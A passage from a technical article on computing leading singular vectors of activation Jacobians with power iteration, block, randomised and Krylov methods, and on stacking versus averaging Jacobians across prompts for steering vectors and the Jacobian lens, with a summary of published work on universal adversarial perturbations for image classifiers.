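which is zero when $v$ is a singular vector. The loop has already computed both terms, so the test needs no additional passes. In the basis of singular vectors, the residual is $\sum_i(\sigma_i^2 - \sigma^2)\,c_i v_i$. As long as $\sigma$ is greater than $\sigma_2$, every coefficient from $i = 2$ onwards satisfies $|\sigma_i^2 - \sigma^2| \ge \sigma^2 - \sigma_2^2$. This gives

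$$\sin\theta \le \frac{\|r\|}{\sigma^2 - \sigma_2^2}.$$

In the two-by-two example, the residual after two rounds has length 0.341, and the bound is $0.341/24.18 = 0.014$, which matches the table. In the 45-degree case, $\|r\|/\sigma^2$ is only 1%, but $\sigma^2 - \sigma_2^2$ is also about 1% of $\sigma^2$. The bound is then 1, so it correctly gives no assurance about the direction. A tolerance on the residual has a clear meaning only alongside an estimate of $\sigma_2$, which is one reason to compute at least two vectors.

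Krishna and colleagues also confirmed that $\|J^{\mathsf T}u_1\|/\sigma_1$ was within 1.3% of one, but this check is weaker than it looks. Since $r$ is orthogonal to $v$, the ratio equals $\sqrt{1 + (\|r\|/\sigma^2)^2}$, so a value of 1.013 allows a relative residual of 0.16.

The residual is zero for every singular vector, so a small residual does not guarantee that the iteration has found $v_1$. If the starting vector has a very small $c_1$, the iteration can stay near $v_2$ for many rounds with a small residual. Running it again from another random vector would usually reveal this. If rounding gives the products errors of 1%, which is realistic in bfloat16, the relative residual will level off near 0.01.

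### Several vectors at once

Running the iteration on several columns separately would turn all of them towards $v_1$. In the two-by-two example, the $v_2$ component shrinks by a factor of 11 per round, so after seven or eight rounds the columns would be indistinguishable in 32-bit arithmetic. Block power iteration prevents this by re-orthonormalizing the columns after every product.

The code below uses $b$ columns to find $k$ singular vectors. It continues from the loop that builds the two graphs once:

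```python
k, b = 12, 20                                    # wanted and total columns
V, _ = torch.linalg.qr(torch.randn(d, b))
opts = dict(retain_graph=True, is_grads_batched=True)

for _ in range(num_iters):
    JV, = grad(g, u, grad_outputs=V.T, **opts)        # (b, 1, T, d)
    W,  = grad(F, delta, grad_outputs=JV, **opts)     # (b, d)
    V, _ = torch.linalg.qr(W.T)                       # (d, b)

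# Rayleigh-Ritz
JV, = grad(g, u, grad_outputs=V.T, **opts)
U, S, Rt = torch.linalg.svd(JV.flatten(1).T, full_matrices=False)
V, U, S = (V @ Rt.T)[:, :k], U[:, :k], S[:k]
```

With `is_grads_batched=True`, PyTorch treats the first dimension of the incoming gradient as a batch and runs all $b$ backward passes together. QR decomposition, which splits a matrix into orthonormal and triangular factors, re-orthogonalises the columns. Ayyub uses Gram–Schmidt, which subtracts from each column its components along the earlier ones.

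Lowell and Kastner's written version of the algorithm seems to swap the two QR factors. It takes the eigenvalues from the factor named $Q$ and the next vectors from the other, but the vectors should come from the orthonormal factor and the eigenvalues from the triangular one.

The loop makes the columns of $V$ span nearly the same space as the leading singular vectors, but each column may still mix several of them. The Rayleigh–Ritz step separates them by rotating $V$ by the eigenvectors of the $b \times b$ matrix $V^{\mathsf T}J^{\mathsf T}JV$. The code gets the same rotation from a singular value decomposition of $JV$, which also returns the $\sigma_i$ and $u_i$ and avoids squaring the singular values.

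The two-by-two example shows how many iterations the rotation can save. With starting columns $(1, 0)$ and $(0, 1)$, one round and a QR decomposition make the first column proportional to $(25, 6)$, a ratio of 0.24 instead of the exact 0.266. But the starting columns already span the whole plane, so Rayleigh–Ritz on them decomposes $J^{\mathsf T}J$ itself and returns both singular vectors exactly.

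In larger problems, the Rayleigh–Ritz rotation changes the convergence rate. Without it, the first column converges like ordinary power iteration, with its error shrinking by about $(\sigma_2/\sigma_1)^2$ per round. With it, the error in $v_i$ shrinks by about $(\sigma_{b+1}/\sigma_i)^2$ per round for a block of $b$ vectors, because the remaining error comes only from directions outside the block. Suppose the singular values are 10, 9.5, 9 and then 5 for all the others. A single vector needs about 45 rounds to come within 0.01 radians of $v_1$, but a block of three needs about 8 rounds for all three vectors.

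Spare columns speed up convergence. If the program iterates on $b = 20$ columns to find $k = 12$ vectors, the twelfth vector converges at the rate $(\sigma_{21}/\sigma_{12})^2$ instead of $(\sigma_{13}/\sigma_{12})^2$. The program then discards the last eight columns, which are the least accurate.

### Nearly equal singular values, and signs

If $\sigma_i = \sigma_{i+1} = \sigma$, every combination of the two vectors is also a singular vector:

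$$J^{\mathsf T}J\,(\alpha v_i + \beta v_{i+1}) = \sigma^2(\alpha v_i + \beta v_{i+1}).$$

The matrix then determines the plane that contains $v_i$ and $v_{i+1}$, but any two perpendicular directions in that plane are equally valid singular vectors. The pair that a program returns depends on its random start.

When the values are close but not equal, the vectors exist but are fragile. Let $\sigma_i = 10$ and $\sigma_{i+1} = 9.9$, with squares 100 and 98.01, and suppose rounding or a small change in the prompt adds an off-diagonal entry of 1 between the two directions in $J^{\mathsf T}J$. This is a 1% error, and it rotates both singular vectors by

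$$\tfrac12\arctan\!\left(\frac{2}{100 - 98.01}\right) \approx 23^\circ.$$

If the next singular value is 5, the same error between $v_{i+1}$ and the next singular vector tilts the plane by less than one degree. The plane is therefore more reliable to report than the two vectors.

To compare two runs with bases $V_a$ and $V_b$, one can compute the singular values of $V_a^{\mathsf T}V_b$. These are the cosines of the angles between the subspaces, and they do not depend on how each run rotated its vectors. If the cosines are all close to 1 but the individual vectors disagree, the runs converged to nearly the same subspace but with different bases.

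Even a well-separated singular vector is determined only up to sign, because replacing $v_i$ and $u_i$ by $-v_i$ and $-u_i$ leaves $\sigma_i u_i v_i^{\mathsf T}$ unchanged. In the two-by-two example, starting from $(-1, 1)$ instead of $(1, -1)$ leads to $-v_1$. Small steps along $v_i$ and $-v_i$ produce equal and opposite responses, so there is no basis in the Jacobian for preferring either sign.

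Steering uses much larger steps, at which the two signs of a vector need not produce opposite responses. Ayyub tested only one sign of each vector when mapping Qwen3-8B, found that many vectors were sensitive to the sign, and recommends checking both. A rule such as making the largest entry positive helps keep records consistent but does not predict which sign will change the model's behaviour in the desired way.

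### A few columns at a time

Iterating on a block of vectors requires memory for all its columns at once. *Discovering Interpretable Directions in the Semantic Latent Space of Diffusion Models* (Haas, Huberman-Spiegelglas and colleagues, 2023) gives a batched algorithm and a sequential one that uses less memory. Diffusion models generate images by removing noise in many steps. The Jacobian's source is the narrowest layer of the denoising network, and its target is the network's noise prediction. In the face model used in the paper, the source has 32,768 activations and the target has 196,608 numbers, so the full Jacobian would have 6.4 billion entries and take up 26 GB.

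Haas and colleagues' batched algorithm starts from a matrix $V$ with random orthonormal columns and computes $JV$ with forward-mode differentiation. One VJP per column then gives $J^{\mathsf T}JV$. In every round, they apply a singular value decomposition to this product instead of a QR decomposition. Its left singular vectors, which are orthonormal and sorted by singular value, become the next columns of $V$, and its singular values converge to the $\sigma_i^2$. Once the columns span the right subspace, this decomposition also separates the individual vectors, so it replaces a final Rayleigh–Ritz step. They cite a textbook for the proof of convergence and do not specify the stopping criterion.

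The sequential version finds a few columns, stores them and goes on to the next few. At the start of each round, it removes any components along the vectors already found:

$$\Phi \leftarrow \left[I - V(V^{\mathsf T}V)^{-1}V^{\mathsf T}\right]\Phi,$$

where $V$ holds the finished vectors and $\Phi$ the current ones. With one column at a time, the memory needed is close to that of a single product.

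Haas and colleagues warn that smaller batches take longer, partly because the program loses parallelism. Smaller batches may also need many more products. With singular values 10, 9.5, 9 and 5 again, computing one vector at a time takes about 45 rounds for $v_1$, 43 for $v_2$ and 8 for $v_3$, or 96 products in total, while a block of three takes about 24 products. If $v_1$ has not converged, part of it also remains in the space searched for the later columns, which will then recover it again. When memory is tight, it is better to choose batches that keep similar singular values together.

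### Randomised SVD and Krylov methods

Randomised SVD is the shortest method of this kind, taking one block of JVPs and one block of VJPs. *Finding structure with randomness* (Halko, Martinsson and Tropp, 2009) popularised it. The program multiplies $J$ by a random block $\Omega$ with $b$ columns and orthonormalises the result to get a target-shaped block $Q$. It then computes $J^{\mathsf T}Q$ and takes the SVD of this narrow matrix.

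Repeating the two multiplications before the final decomposition gives randomised subspace iteration, which is block power iteration with a random start and a fixed number of rounds. Ayyub found that randomised SVD converged slightly faster but kept block power iteration because the code for it already existed. The small difference is unsurprising, since both methods need the same kinds of product.

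Block Krylov methods use the same products more efficiently. Power iteration discards every block except the latest, while a Krylov method keeps them all and applies Rayleigh–Ritz to the space spanned by

$$V_0,\quad J^{\mathsf T}JV_0,\quad (J^{\mathsf T}J)^2V_0,\quad \dots,\quad (J^{\mathsf T}J)^qV_0.$$

The block Krylov space contains the columns of $p(J^{\mathsf T}J)V_0$ for every polynomial $p$ of degree up to $q$, while power iteration uses only $x^q$. Musco and Musco (2015), in *Randomized Block Krylov Methods for Stronger and Faster Approximate Singular Value Decomposition*, explain the advantage through Chebyshev polynomials, which stay small over the range of the unwanted eigenvalues and grow quickly above it. These polynomials suppress the unwanted directions almost as well as a monomial of much higher degree.

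The Lanczos method is the version with one starting column. For the random start in 5,120 dimensions, the classical Chebyshev bound gives the number of rounds needed for the Krylov space to contain a vector within 0.01 radians of $v_1$.

| $\sigma_2/\sigma_1$ | Rounds of power iteration | Rounds of Lanczos |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 7 | 4 |
| 0.9 | 43 | 11 |
| 0.99 | 442 | 34 |

If two singular values are exactly equal, Lanczos with a single starting vector can find only one direction in the plane of their singular vectors, because every vector in the Krylov space contains the two in the proportion set by the starting vector. To span all the directions, a block needs at least as many columns as there are equal singular values.

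Tropp and Webber give error bounds for all three randomised methods. Let $\hat J$ be the approximation of $J$ that the method returns, $k$ the number of wanted directions, $b \ge k + 2$ the number of columns and $m$ the number of block multiplications by $J$ or $J^{\mathsf T}$. One round of power iteration uses two such multiplications. With

$$S = 1 + \frac{k}{b-k-1}\sum_{i>k}\frac{\sigma_i^2}{\sigma_{k+1}^2},$$

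the expected value of $\|J - \hat J\|^2/\sigma_{k+1}^2$ is at most

$$S, \qquad S^{1/(m-1)} \qquad\text{and}\qquad \exp\!\left(\frac{(\ln 4S)^2}{4(m-2)^2}\right)$$

for randomised SVD, subspace iteration and block Krylov iteration respectively. The norm is the largest singular value of the difference, and no approximation of rank $k$ can do better than $\sigma_{k+1}$.

The sum in $S$ is large when the singular values decay slowly. In the worst case for $d = 5{,}120$ and $k = 12$, all the singular values from the thirteenth onwards are equal. With 25 columns, $S$ is then 5,109, and the bounds on the root-mean-square error are as follows.

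| Block multiplications | Randomised SVD | Subspace iteration | Block Krylov |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | $71\,\sigma_{13}$ | | |
| 10 | | $1.61\,\sigma_{13}$ | $1.21\,\sigma_{13}$ |
| 20 | | $1.25\,\sigma_{13}$ | $1.04\,\sigma_{13}$ |

Tropp and Webber show that two multiplications can give very inaccurate results on a noisy matrix. Their example has 10,000 rows and columns, a few large singular values and a long tail of small ones. Randomised SVD, which uses two multiplications, returned 0.270 for an entry whose true value was 1.001 when run with a block of 100 columns, and 0.779 with 1,000 columns. After five multiplications with 100 columns, subspace iteration returned 0.997 and block Krylov iteration returned 0.999. A Jacobian whose singular values are nearly equal beyond the fifth resembles this matrix, so it needs repeated multiplications.

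A good approximation of the matrix does not guarantee good singular vectors. Musco and Musco describe a matrix whose $k+1$ largest singular values are equal. The best rank-$k$ error in the spectral norm is then $\sigma_{k+1} = \sigma_1$, and any $k$ directions achieve it, however poor. They saw a milder version in data on products bought together on Amazon. For $k = 30$, a method without repeated multiplications came within 4% of the best spectral-norm error, but its directions captured noticeably less variance than the true singular vectors.

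Their own guarantee applies to each vector separately. In the notation used here, every returned direction $z_i$ satisfies

$$\big|\,\|Jv_i\|^2 - \|Jz_i\|^2\,\big| \le \varepsilon\,\sigma_{k+1}^2.$$

Subspace iteration and block Krylov iteration, each with a Rayleigh–Ritz step at the end, can guarantee that each computed vector $z_i$ produces nearly as large a response as the true singular vector $v_i$, though the two may point in different directions. This takes a number of rounds proportional to $\ln d/\varepsilon$ for subspace iteration and $\ln d/\sqrt\varepsilon$ for block Krylov iteration, however close the singular values are. The guarantee is often sufficient for finding sensitive directions.

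Tropp and Webber suggest subspace iteration when storage is limited, since Krylov methods must keep all their blocks. Storage is hardly a concern when one vector of length 5,120 perturbs every token. A block of 25 such vectors takes 0.5 MB in 32-bit precision, so twenty rounds add only 10 MB to a calculation whose graphs take gigabytes. The program should orthogonalise each new block against all the earlier ones, because successive powers become nearly parallel, but this is quick with so few vectors.

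Existing libraries already implement most of what is needed. Sun (2020), in *Solving Inverse Problems with Hybrid Deep Image Priors*, passed double-backward products to ARPACK, a library of Krylov eigenvalue routines, and obtained the 10,000 largest singular values of a Jacobian with their vectors. The Jacobian related 980,787 network weights to the 49,152 numbers in an image. Sun worked with $JJ^{\mathsf T}$, which was smaller than $J^{\mathsf T}J$, but for the Jacobians in this article $J^{\mathsf T}J$ is the smaller one or the same size. SciPy's `svds` function calls ARPACK and needs only functions for $Jv$ and $J^{\mathsf T}u$, but it requests one product at a time, so the products can't be batched. For the Jacobians between neighbouring layers, Lowell and Kastner used PyTorch's implementation of LOBPCG, a block method that keeps three blocks of vectors instead of the whole history.

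### Five rounds and fifteen passes

Ayyub reports that block power iteration converged in under five iterations for every model and layer pair tested. The write-up does not define convergence or give a tolerance, residual or comparison between runs, and the published loop runs for a fixed number of rounds.

The 15 passes per layer pair, five rounds of three, can cover 12 vectors only if each pass processes all 12 columns as a batch. Batching saves time, but the arithmetic still grows with the number of columns. If one unit is a forward pass between source and target, 12 columns and five rounds with reused graphs take 2 units to set up, 120 for the products and 12 for the Rayleigh–Ritz step. The total is 134, about nine times the advertised 15. Eight spare columns would raise it to 222. This is still much less computation than forming the whole Jacobian column by column, which would take more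 than 5,000 units.

Whether five rounds are enough depends on the vector. From a random start in 5,120 dimensions, five rounds estimate $v_i$ to within about 0.01 radians if $\sigma_{b+1}$, the first singular value outside the block, is at most about 0.41 times $\sigma_i$. A few leading vectors whose singular values are much larger than the rest could easily meet this condition. If the values below $\sigma_{b+1}$ fall off quickly, a ratio of 0.6 may be enough.

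Ayyub also observes that the singular values are nearly equal beyond roughly the fifth, which makes the lower-ranked vectors noisy. The claim of convergence cannot strictly hold for those vectors. If $\sigma_{b+1}$ is 95% of $\sigma_8$, five rounds reduce the unwanted component only by a factor of $0.95^{10} \approx 0.6$. The singular values could still have looked settled, since every direction spanned by vectors with nearly equal singular values produces a response of nearly the same size.

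If we compute 12 singular vectors and a group of similar singular values runs from the sixth past the twelfth, even the 12-dimensional subspace is unreliable, because a small change can swap a direction in the subspace for one outside it. Spare columns solve this only if the block extends beyond the end of the group. Ayyub added some and found that they reduced the noise, but did not have the budget to repeat many of the experiments with more.

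Ayyub found that some of the noisy vectors still steered the model. However, "the ninth singular vector" in such a group is just one sensitive direction from one run. Reproducing its effect requires the saved vector, because a run with a different seed may return another mixture. Running a few layer pairs with two different seeds would show how many of the 12 vectors are stable, but it would double the computation for those pairs.

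## One direction for many prompts: stacked and averaged Jacobians

Every prompt has its own activation Jacobian, so power iteration on one prompt finds the most sensitive direction for that prompt alone. A steering vector usually has to work on many prompts. Given the Jacobians $J_1, \dots, J_N$ of $N$ prompts, we can stack them vertically or average them, and the two choices lead to different directions.

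Stacking maximises the total squared response,

$$\sum_i \|J_i v\|^2 = v^{\mathsf T}\Big(\sum_i J_i^{\mathsf T}J_i\Big)v,$$

while averaging maximises the length of the mean response,

$$\|\bar Jv\|^2 = v^{\mathsf T}\bar J^{\mathsf T}\bar J\,v, \qquad \bar J = \frac1N\sum_i J_i.$$

Power iteration therefore multiplies by $\sum_i J_i^{\mathsf T}J_i$ for the stacked Jacobian and by $\bar J^{\mathsf T}\bar J$ for the averaged one. Stacking takes only the size of each prompt's response into account, while averaging adds the responses as vectors, so they must also point in similar directions to give a large result.

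The extreme case is $J_2 = -J_1$. The average is the zero matrix, and power iteration has nothing to find. The stack gives $2J_1^{\mathsf T}J_1$, which has the same right singular vectors as $J_1$. In a less extreme case, with

$$J_1 = \begin{pmatrix} 3 & 0 \\ 0 & 2 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad J_2 = \begin{pmatrix} -3 & 0 \\ 0 & 2 \end{pmatrix},$$

the sum $J_1^{\mathsf T}J_1 + J_2^{\mathsf T}J_2$ is $\mathrm{diag}(18, 8)$, so stacking picks the first coordinate. The average is $\mathrm{diag}(0, 2)$, so averaging picks the second. A step along the first coordinate has a larger effect on both prompts, but the effects are opposite.

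An identity connects the two measures:

$$\frac1N\sum_i\|J_iv\|^2 = \|\bar Jv\|^2 + \frac1N\sum_i\|J_iv - \bar Jv\|^2.$$

The stacked response is the averaged response plus the spread around it. A direction with a large stacked response and a small averaged one has a large effect on the network's activations, but that effect depends on the prompt.

One sensitive prompt can supply most of the stacked response, so a high total does not guarantee a large response in every prompt. Doubling $J_i$ quadruples that prompt's term in the sum. Long prompts also contribute more rows if the target includes all positions. Dividing each $J_i^{\mathsf T}J_i$ by the prompt's length, or by an estimate of its largest eigenvalue, would limit both effects.

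### The two products without the matrices

For the stack, the program computes $J_i^{\mathsf T}(J_iv)$ separately for each prompt and adds the results. For the average, it has to finish the mean of all the JVPs before it can start the VJPs:

$$w = \frac1N\sum_i J_iv, \qquad \bar J^{\mathsf T}\bar Jv = \frac1N\sum_i J_i^{\mathsf T}w.$$

If the prompts fit into one batch, the four-step loop needs almost no changes. The source hook adds the same $\delta$ to every prompt, so the target has shape $(N, T, d)$ and its Jacobian with respect to $\delta$ is already the stack. Taking the mean of the target activations over the batch gives a function whose Jacobian is $\bar J$:

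```python
F = saved["F"] * mask[..., None]    # stacked: all real positions, (N, T, d)
F = saved["F"][:, -1].mean(0)       # averaged: last position only, (d,)
```

Only one of these lines is used, and steps 2 to 4 then run as before. The mask removes padding tokens from the stack. The second line assumes any padding comes before the text.

Stacking works even if the Jacobians have different numbers of rows, but averaging requires them all to have the same shape. Prompts of 80 and 100 tokens produce Jacobians with different numbers of rows, so the program must choose one target position or average over positions before averaging across prompts.

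A batch keeps the graphs of all its prompts in memory. For Qwen3-14B, the two graphs take roughly 2 GB for a 100-token prompt, or 64 GB for 32 such prompts, on top of the weights. Processing the prompts one at a time saves this memory but requires rebuilding the graphs in each round. With double backward, the stacked Jacobian then takes four units of computation per prompt, as in Ayyub's loop. The averaged Jacobian takes five, because each prompt needs a second forward run for its VJP after $w$ is ready.

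### Stacking image Jacobians to fool a classifier

Khrulkov and Oseledets used stacking in 2017 to construct universal adversarial perturbations, each a single small pattern that changes a classifier's prediction for most images it is added to. The source is again the image, and the target is a hidden layer. They reasoned that a pattern that strongly disturbs the hidden layer for many images would probably also change the predicted class.

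For the first pooling layer of VGG-19 and 64 images, the stacked Jacobian would have about 51 million rows and 150,528 columns. Storing it would take roughly 30 TB, so the method computes only its products with vectors.

An attacker usually limits the change to each pixel, which is a limit on the largest entry of the perturbation and not on its Euclidean length. Khrulkov and Oseledets therefore maximised $\|Av\|_q$ subject to $\|v\|_p = 1$, where $A$ is the stacked Jacobian and

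$$\|x\|_r = \Big(\sum_k |x_k|^r\Big)^{1/r}, \qquad \|x\|_\infty = \max_k|x_k|.$$

They call the solution the $(p,q)$-singular vector. The generalised power method, which they credit to Boyd, finds it by repeating

$$v \leftarrow \psi_{p'}\big(A^{\mathsf T}\psi_q(Av)\big), \qquad v \leftarrow \frac{v}{\|v\|_p}, \qquad \psi_r(x) = \mathrm{sign}(x)\,|x|^{r-1},$$

where $\psi_r$ acts on each entry separately and $1/p + 1/p' = 1$. For $p = q = 2$, $p'$ is also 2 and $\psi_2(x) = x$, so the update becomes $v \leftarrow A^{\mathsf T}Av$ followed by ordinary normalisation. This is the power iteration of the previous section.

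The functions $\psi$ come from the maximisation. The gradient of $\|Av\|_q^q$ is $q\,A^{\mathsf T}\psi_q(Av)$. The vector with $\|v\|_p = 1$ that has the largest dot product with a gradient $g$ is proportional to $\psi_{p'}(g)$. Each round moves to this vector for the current gradient. Because $\|Av\|_q^q$ is a convex function of $v$, the response can't decrease from one round to the next. For general $p$ and $q$, however, the iteration may stop at a local maximum.

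With $p = \infty$ we have $p' = 1$, and $\psi_1$ keeps only the sign of each entry, so every pixel changes by the full permitted amount, up or down. Take the two-by-two example with $J^{\mathsf T}J = \begin{pmatrix} 25 & 6 \\ 6 & 4 \end{pmatrix}$, $p = \infty$ and $q = 2$. Multiplying the starting vector $(1, -1)$ by $J^{\mathsf T}J$ gives $(19, 2)$, whose signs are $(1, 1)$. Multiplying $(1, 1)$ gives $(31, 10)$, which has the same signs, so the iteration has converged. The response grows from $\sqrt{17} \approx 4.1$ to $\sqrt{41} \approx 6.4$. The entries of the ordinary singular vector are in the ratio 1 to 0.266, so its direction is considerably different from $(1, 1)$.

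Khrulkov and Oseledets used $p = \infty$ and mostly $q = 10$, and computed every perturbation from the same 64 images. They allowed each pixel to change by up to 10 on a scale of 0 to 255 and tested the perturbations on 50,000 ImageNet validation images. The fooling rate is the share of images whose predicted class changes. For the best layer in each network, it was 60% for VGG-19, 52% for VGG-16 and 44% for ResNet50.

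For the second pooling layer of VGG-19, 16 images were enough to reach a fooling rate of 56%, and with $q = 5$ the rate levelled off at about 63%. Drawing a new batch in each round made almost no difference. Khrulkov and Oseledets estimated that computing a perturbation with a fooling rate of about 60% takes roughly a minute with 32 images and 30 rounds. The earlier algorithm for universal perturbations, run on the same hardware with 128 images, took about ten minutes and reached a rate of roughly 20%.

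The patterns also transferred between networks. The VGG-19 pattern fooled VGG-16 on 60% of images and ResNet50 on 47%, more than either network's own pattern did. Many of the patterns look like edges, and Khrulkov and Oseledets suggest that they disrupt the edge detection that all these networks learn.

A larger singular value did not mean a higher fooling rate, as the results for four layers of the VGG networks show.

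| Layer | VGG-16 singular value | VGG-16 fooling rate | VGG-19 singular value | VGG-19 fooling rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second pooling layer | 1,166 | 52% | 785 | 60% |
| Block 3, convolution 1 | 2,200 | 39% | 1,275 | 33% |
| Block 3, convolution 2 | 3,147 | 50% | 1,601 | 50% |
| Block 3, convolution 3 | 6,283 | 50% | 3,064 | 52% |

In both networks, the layer with the smallest of the four singular values produced the best pattern. Khrulkov and Oseledets see a rough relationship between a network's singular values and its best fooling rate. They say singular values are generally largest in VGG-19 and smallest in ResNet50, the same order as the best fooling rates. But at all four layers in the table, VGG-16 has a larger singular value than VGG-19.

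Singular values shouldn't be compared across layers, because they depend on how the layers are scaled. In a ReLU network, doubling one layer's weights and biases and halving the next layer's weights doubles the singular value measured between them without changing any prediction. Singular values can therefore be used to rank directions for a given target layer, but not to choose that layer.

### The average behind the Jacobian lens

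The best-known averaged Jacobian is the one in the Jacobian lens. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* defines it for each layer $\ell$ as

$$J_\ell = \operatorname*{mean}_{p,\; s,\; t \ge s}\; J^{(p)}_{t,s}.$$

The block $J^{(p)}_{t,s}$ describes how the final residual stream at position $t$ of prompt $p$ responds to a change in the stream at layer $\ell$ and position $s$. The matrix $J_\ell$ is the average of these blocks over source positions, all target positions from the source onwards, and a thousand prompts from a distribution resembling pretraining text. Averaging is meant to separate a model's general tendency to put a concept into words from how one prompt uses that concept. To read an activation, the lens multiplies it by $J_\ell$, then applies the model's final normalisation and its map from activations to token scores.

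The lens needs the whole matrix because it has to translate any activation, but the averaged product is enough to find the leading singular vectors of $J_\ell$. For a model with $d = 5{,}120$, forming the matrix takes 5,120 backward passes per prompt, while five rounds with 20 columns take about as much arithmetic as 200 backward passes, plus the work of building the graphs. However, a backward pass from the final layer goes through all the earlier ones, so the same 5,120 passes can fill the matrices for every source layer.

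*Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts* (2026) points out that the sensitivity is not spread evenly over pairs of positions, so averaging over all of them adds noise from unimportant positions.

### How an average can differ from its members

One might expect the singular vectors of $\bar J$ to resemble those of a typical $J_i$. Ostrow and colleagues show that they need not. In their construction, all the matrices have the same steeply falling singular values and the same set of singular vectors, but each matrix assigns the values to the vectors in a random order. As the number of matrices grows, all the singular values of the average approach the same number. Two matrices are enough to see the effect:

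$$\frac12\left[\begin{pmatrix} 3 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix} + \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 3 \end{pmatrix}\right] = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 0 \\ 0 & 2 \end{pmatrix}.$$

Each matrix has a clear leading direction, but their average has none. Stacking doesn't help, because the sum of the $J_i^{\mathsf T}J_i$ is $\mathrm{diag}(10, 10)$, whose eigenvalues are equal. When different source directions matter for different prompts, both methods lose the spectral gap. When the same source directions matter for every prompt but the responses point in different directions at the target, only averaging loses it.

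Ostrow and colleagues report a mismatch between the average Jacobian and the individual Jacobians in all four language models whose exact Jacobians they computed. The prompts came from 16 datasets, including six languages, program code, recipes and contracts. Some disagreement is expected with prompts this varied. A set of similar prompts, such as questions about shutting a model down, might have a more representative average.

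They also give an exact account of what makes a singular value of the average large. Let $K_{c,\tau}$ be the Jacobian from a source token in context $c$ to the target $\tau$ tokens later, and let $G_c$ be its average over the lags $\tau$. For a unit vector $v$, define

$$a = \mathbb E_{c,\tau}\|K_{c,\tau}v\|, \qquad \rho_\tau = \frac{\mathbb E_c\|G_cv\|}{\mathbb E_{c,\tau}\|K_{c,\tau}v\|}, \qquad \rho_c = \frac{\|\mathbb E_c G_cv\|}{\mathbb E_c\|G_cv\|}.$$

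Here $a$ is the typical size of the response. The lag coherence $\rho_\tau$ measures agreement between responses at different distances from the source token, and the context coherence $\rho_c$ measures agreement between contexts. Both lie between 0 and 1, because the length of a mean can't exceed the mean of the lengths. Multiplying the three factors cancels the denominators, so

$$\sigma_1(\bar J) = \max_{\|v\|=1}\; a(v)\,\rho_\tau(v)\,\rho_c(v).$$

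Suppose a direction produces the responses $(4, 0)$ and $(0, 3)$ at two lags in one context, and $(4, 0)$ and $(0, -3)$ in another. The average length is $a = 3.5$. The means within the contexts are $(2, 1.5)$ and $(2, -1.5)$, each of length 2.5, so $\rho_\tau = 2.5/3.5 \approx 0.71$. The overall mean is $(2, 0)$, so $\rho_c = 2/2.5 = 0.8$. The product $a\,\rho_\tau\,\rho_c$ is 2, the length of the overall mean. A stack would instead use the root-mean-square response, about 3.54, which does not depend on whether the responses point the same way.

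To test the theory, Ostrow and colleagues trained two-layer transformers to predict tokens generated from three independent hidden variables. In one experiment, the variables rotated at different speeds from token to token. The theory gives a lag coherence of 1 for a variable that stays still, 0.35 for one that makes a quarter turn per token and 0.24 for one that makes a half turn. The singular vectors of the averaged Jacobian matched the variables in that order in all eight training runs at the first layer and in seven of eight at the second. Varying the response size or the context coherence also gave the predicted order, although the context results were noisier. The factorisation holds for any set of Jacobians, but the evidence that its factors correspond to recognisable variables comes only from these small models.

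Ostrow and colleagues start their lags at $\tau = 1$, and their matrices for the four language models also use a lag of one token. The lens includes $\tau = 0$, a difference that matters for larger models. At $\tau = 0$, the residual stream carries the perturbation directly to the target, which adds an identity term to the Jacobian. This term is the same in every prompt, so averaging leaves it unchanged.

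### How many prompts an average needs

If the context-specific responses to a direction are independent and have mean zero, averaging $N$ of them reduces their typical length by a factor of $\sqrt N$. About 18% of the length remains with 32 prompts, and about 3% with 1,000. Adding prompts to a stack doesn't remove these responses, because stacking sums their squared lengths, which can't cancel.

Ostrow and colleagues bound the effect of what remains. Write $\bar J = S + E$, where $S$ is the part that all contexts share and $E$ is the average of the context-specific parts. If $\Delta_k$ is the gap between the $k$th and the next singular value of $S$, and it is larger than $\|E\|$, then the largest angle $\theta$ between the spaces of the top $k$ right singular vectors of $\bar J$ and $S$ satisfies

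$$\sin\theta \le \frac{\|E\|}{\Delta_k - \|E\|}.$$

With $\|E\| = 1$ and a gap of 4, the angle is at most about 19 degrees. With the same $\|E\|$ and a gap of less than 2, the bound does not limit the angle.

### Directions that the average treats as unimportant

The right singular vectors of $\bar J$ with small singular values are also of interest. Noroozi, Puranik and Madhow (2026), in *Shaped SAEs*, computed the averaged Jacobian of Gemma-2-2B from 1,000 prompts of up to 64 tokens and decomposed it. The model has $d = 2{,}304$. They call the space of the first 1,536 right singular vectors "live" and the space of the other 768 "quiet", and project activations onto the live space:

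$$h_{\text{live}} = V_{\text{live}}V_{\text{live}}^{\mathsf T}h.$$

They wanted cleaner inputs for sparse autoencoders (SAEs), networks that express an activation as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary. They first tested the projection without an SAE, by training simple classifiers on a handful of activation coordinates. On 36 classification tasks from SAEBench, the projected activations gave higher accuracy than the raw ones at both layers tested, for every size of live space from 768 to 1,792. On a broader set of 113 datasets, the projection made little difference at layer 12 and helped slightly at layer 20. When they added their SAE, the projected and raw versions performed about equally well in most settings.

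The quiet directions still affect the model's predictions. Noroozi and colleagues replaced the activations with their live projections and scored the next-token loss on a scale where 100% is the unmodified model and 0% is the model with the activation set to zero. The score was 95% at layer 12 and 92% at layer 20. When they used the SAE's reconstruction of the live part instead, the score was 89% to 94%, and adding back the exact quiet part raised it to 99%.

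They note that a quiet direction may matter in specific contexts or at intermediate layers, since $\bar J$ averages over contexts and target positions. The first coordinate in the $\mathrm{diag}(\pm3, 2)$ example is such a direction. Computing the stacked response of the quiet vectors would distinguish those with little first-order effect on any of the prompts, which have a small stacked response, from those whose effects cancel in the average, which have a large one.

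Averaging Jacobians within groups of similar activations is a compromise between keeping one matrix per prompt and averaging all prompts into one matrix. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) sorts the activations at each layer into eight clusters, averages the Jacobians within each cluster and combines the eight averages with signed weights. If activations with Jacobians $J_1$ and $-J_1$ fall into different clusters, the two Jacobians don't cancel when averaged, and weights of opposite sign make them add when the averages are combined.

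### Which operator Ayyub's 32 prompts used

Ayyub also computed steering vectors for Qwen3-14B from 32 prompts, which worked about as well as vectors from one prompt. The write-up describes them as right singular vectors of the sum of the Jacobians. Taken literally, the sum is $32\bar J$, which has the same singular vectors as the average. The operator would then be

$$\Big(\sum_i J_i\Big)^{\mathsf T}\Big(\sum_i J_i\Big) = 32^2\,\bar J^{\mathsf T}\bar J,$$

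and the method belongs with the Jacobian lens, not with Khrulkov and Oseledets' stack.

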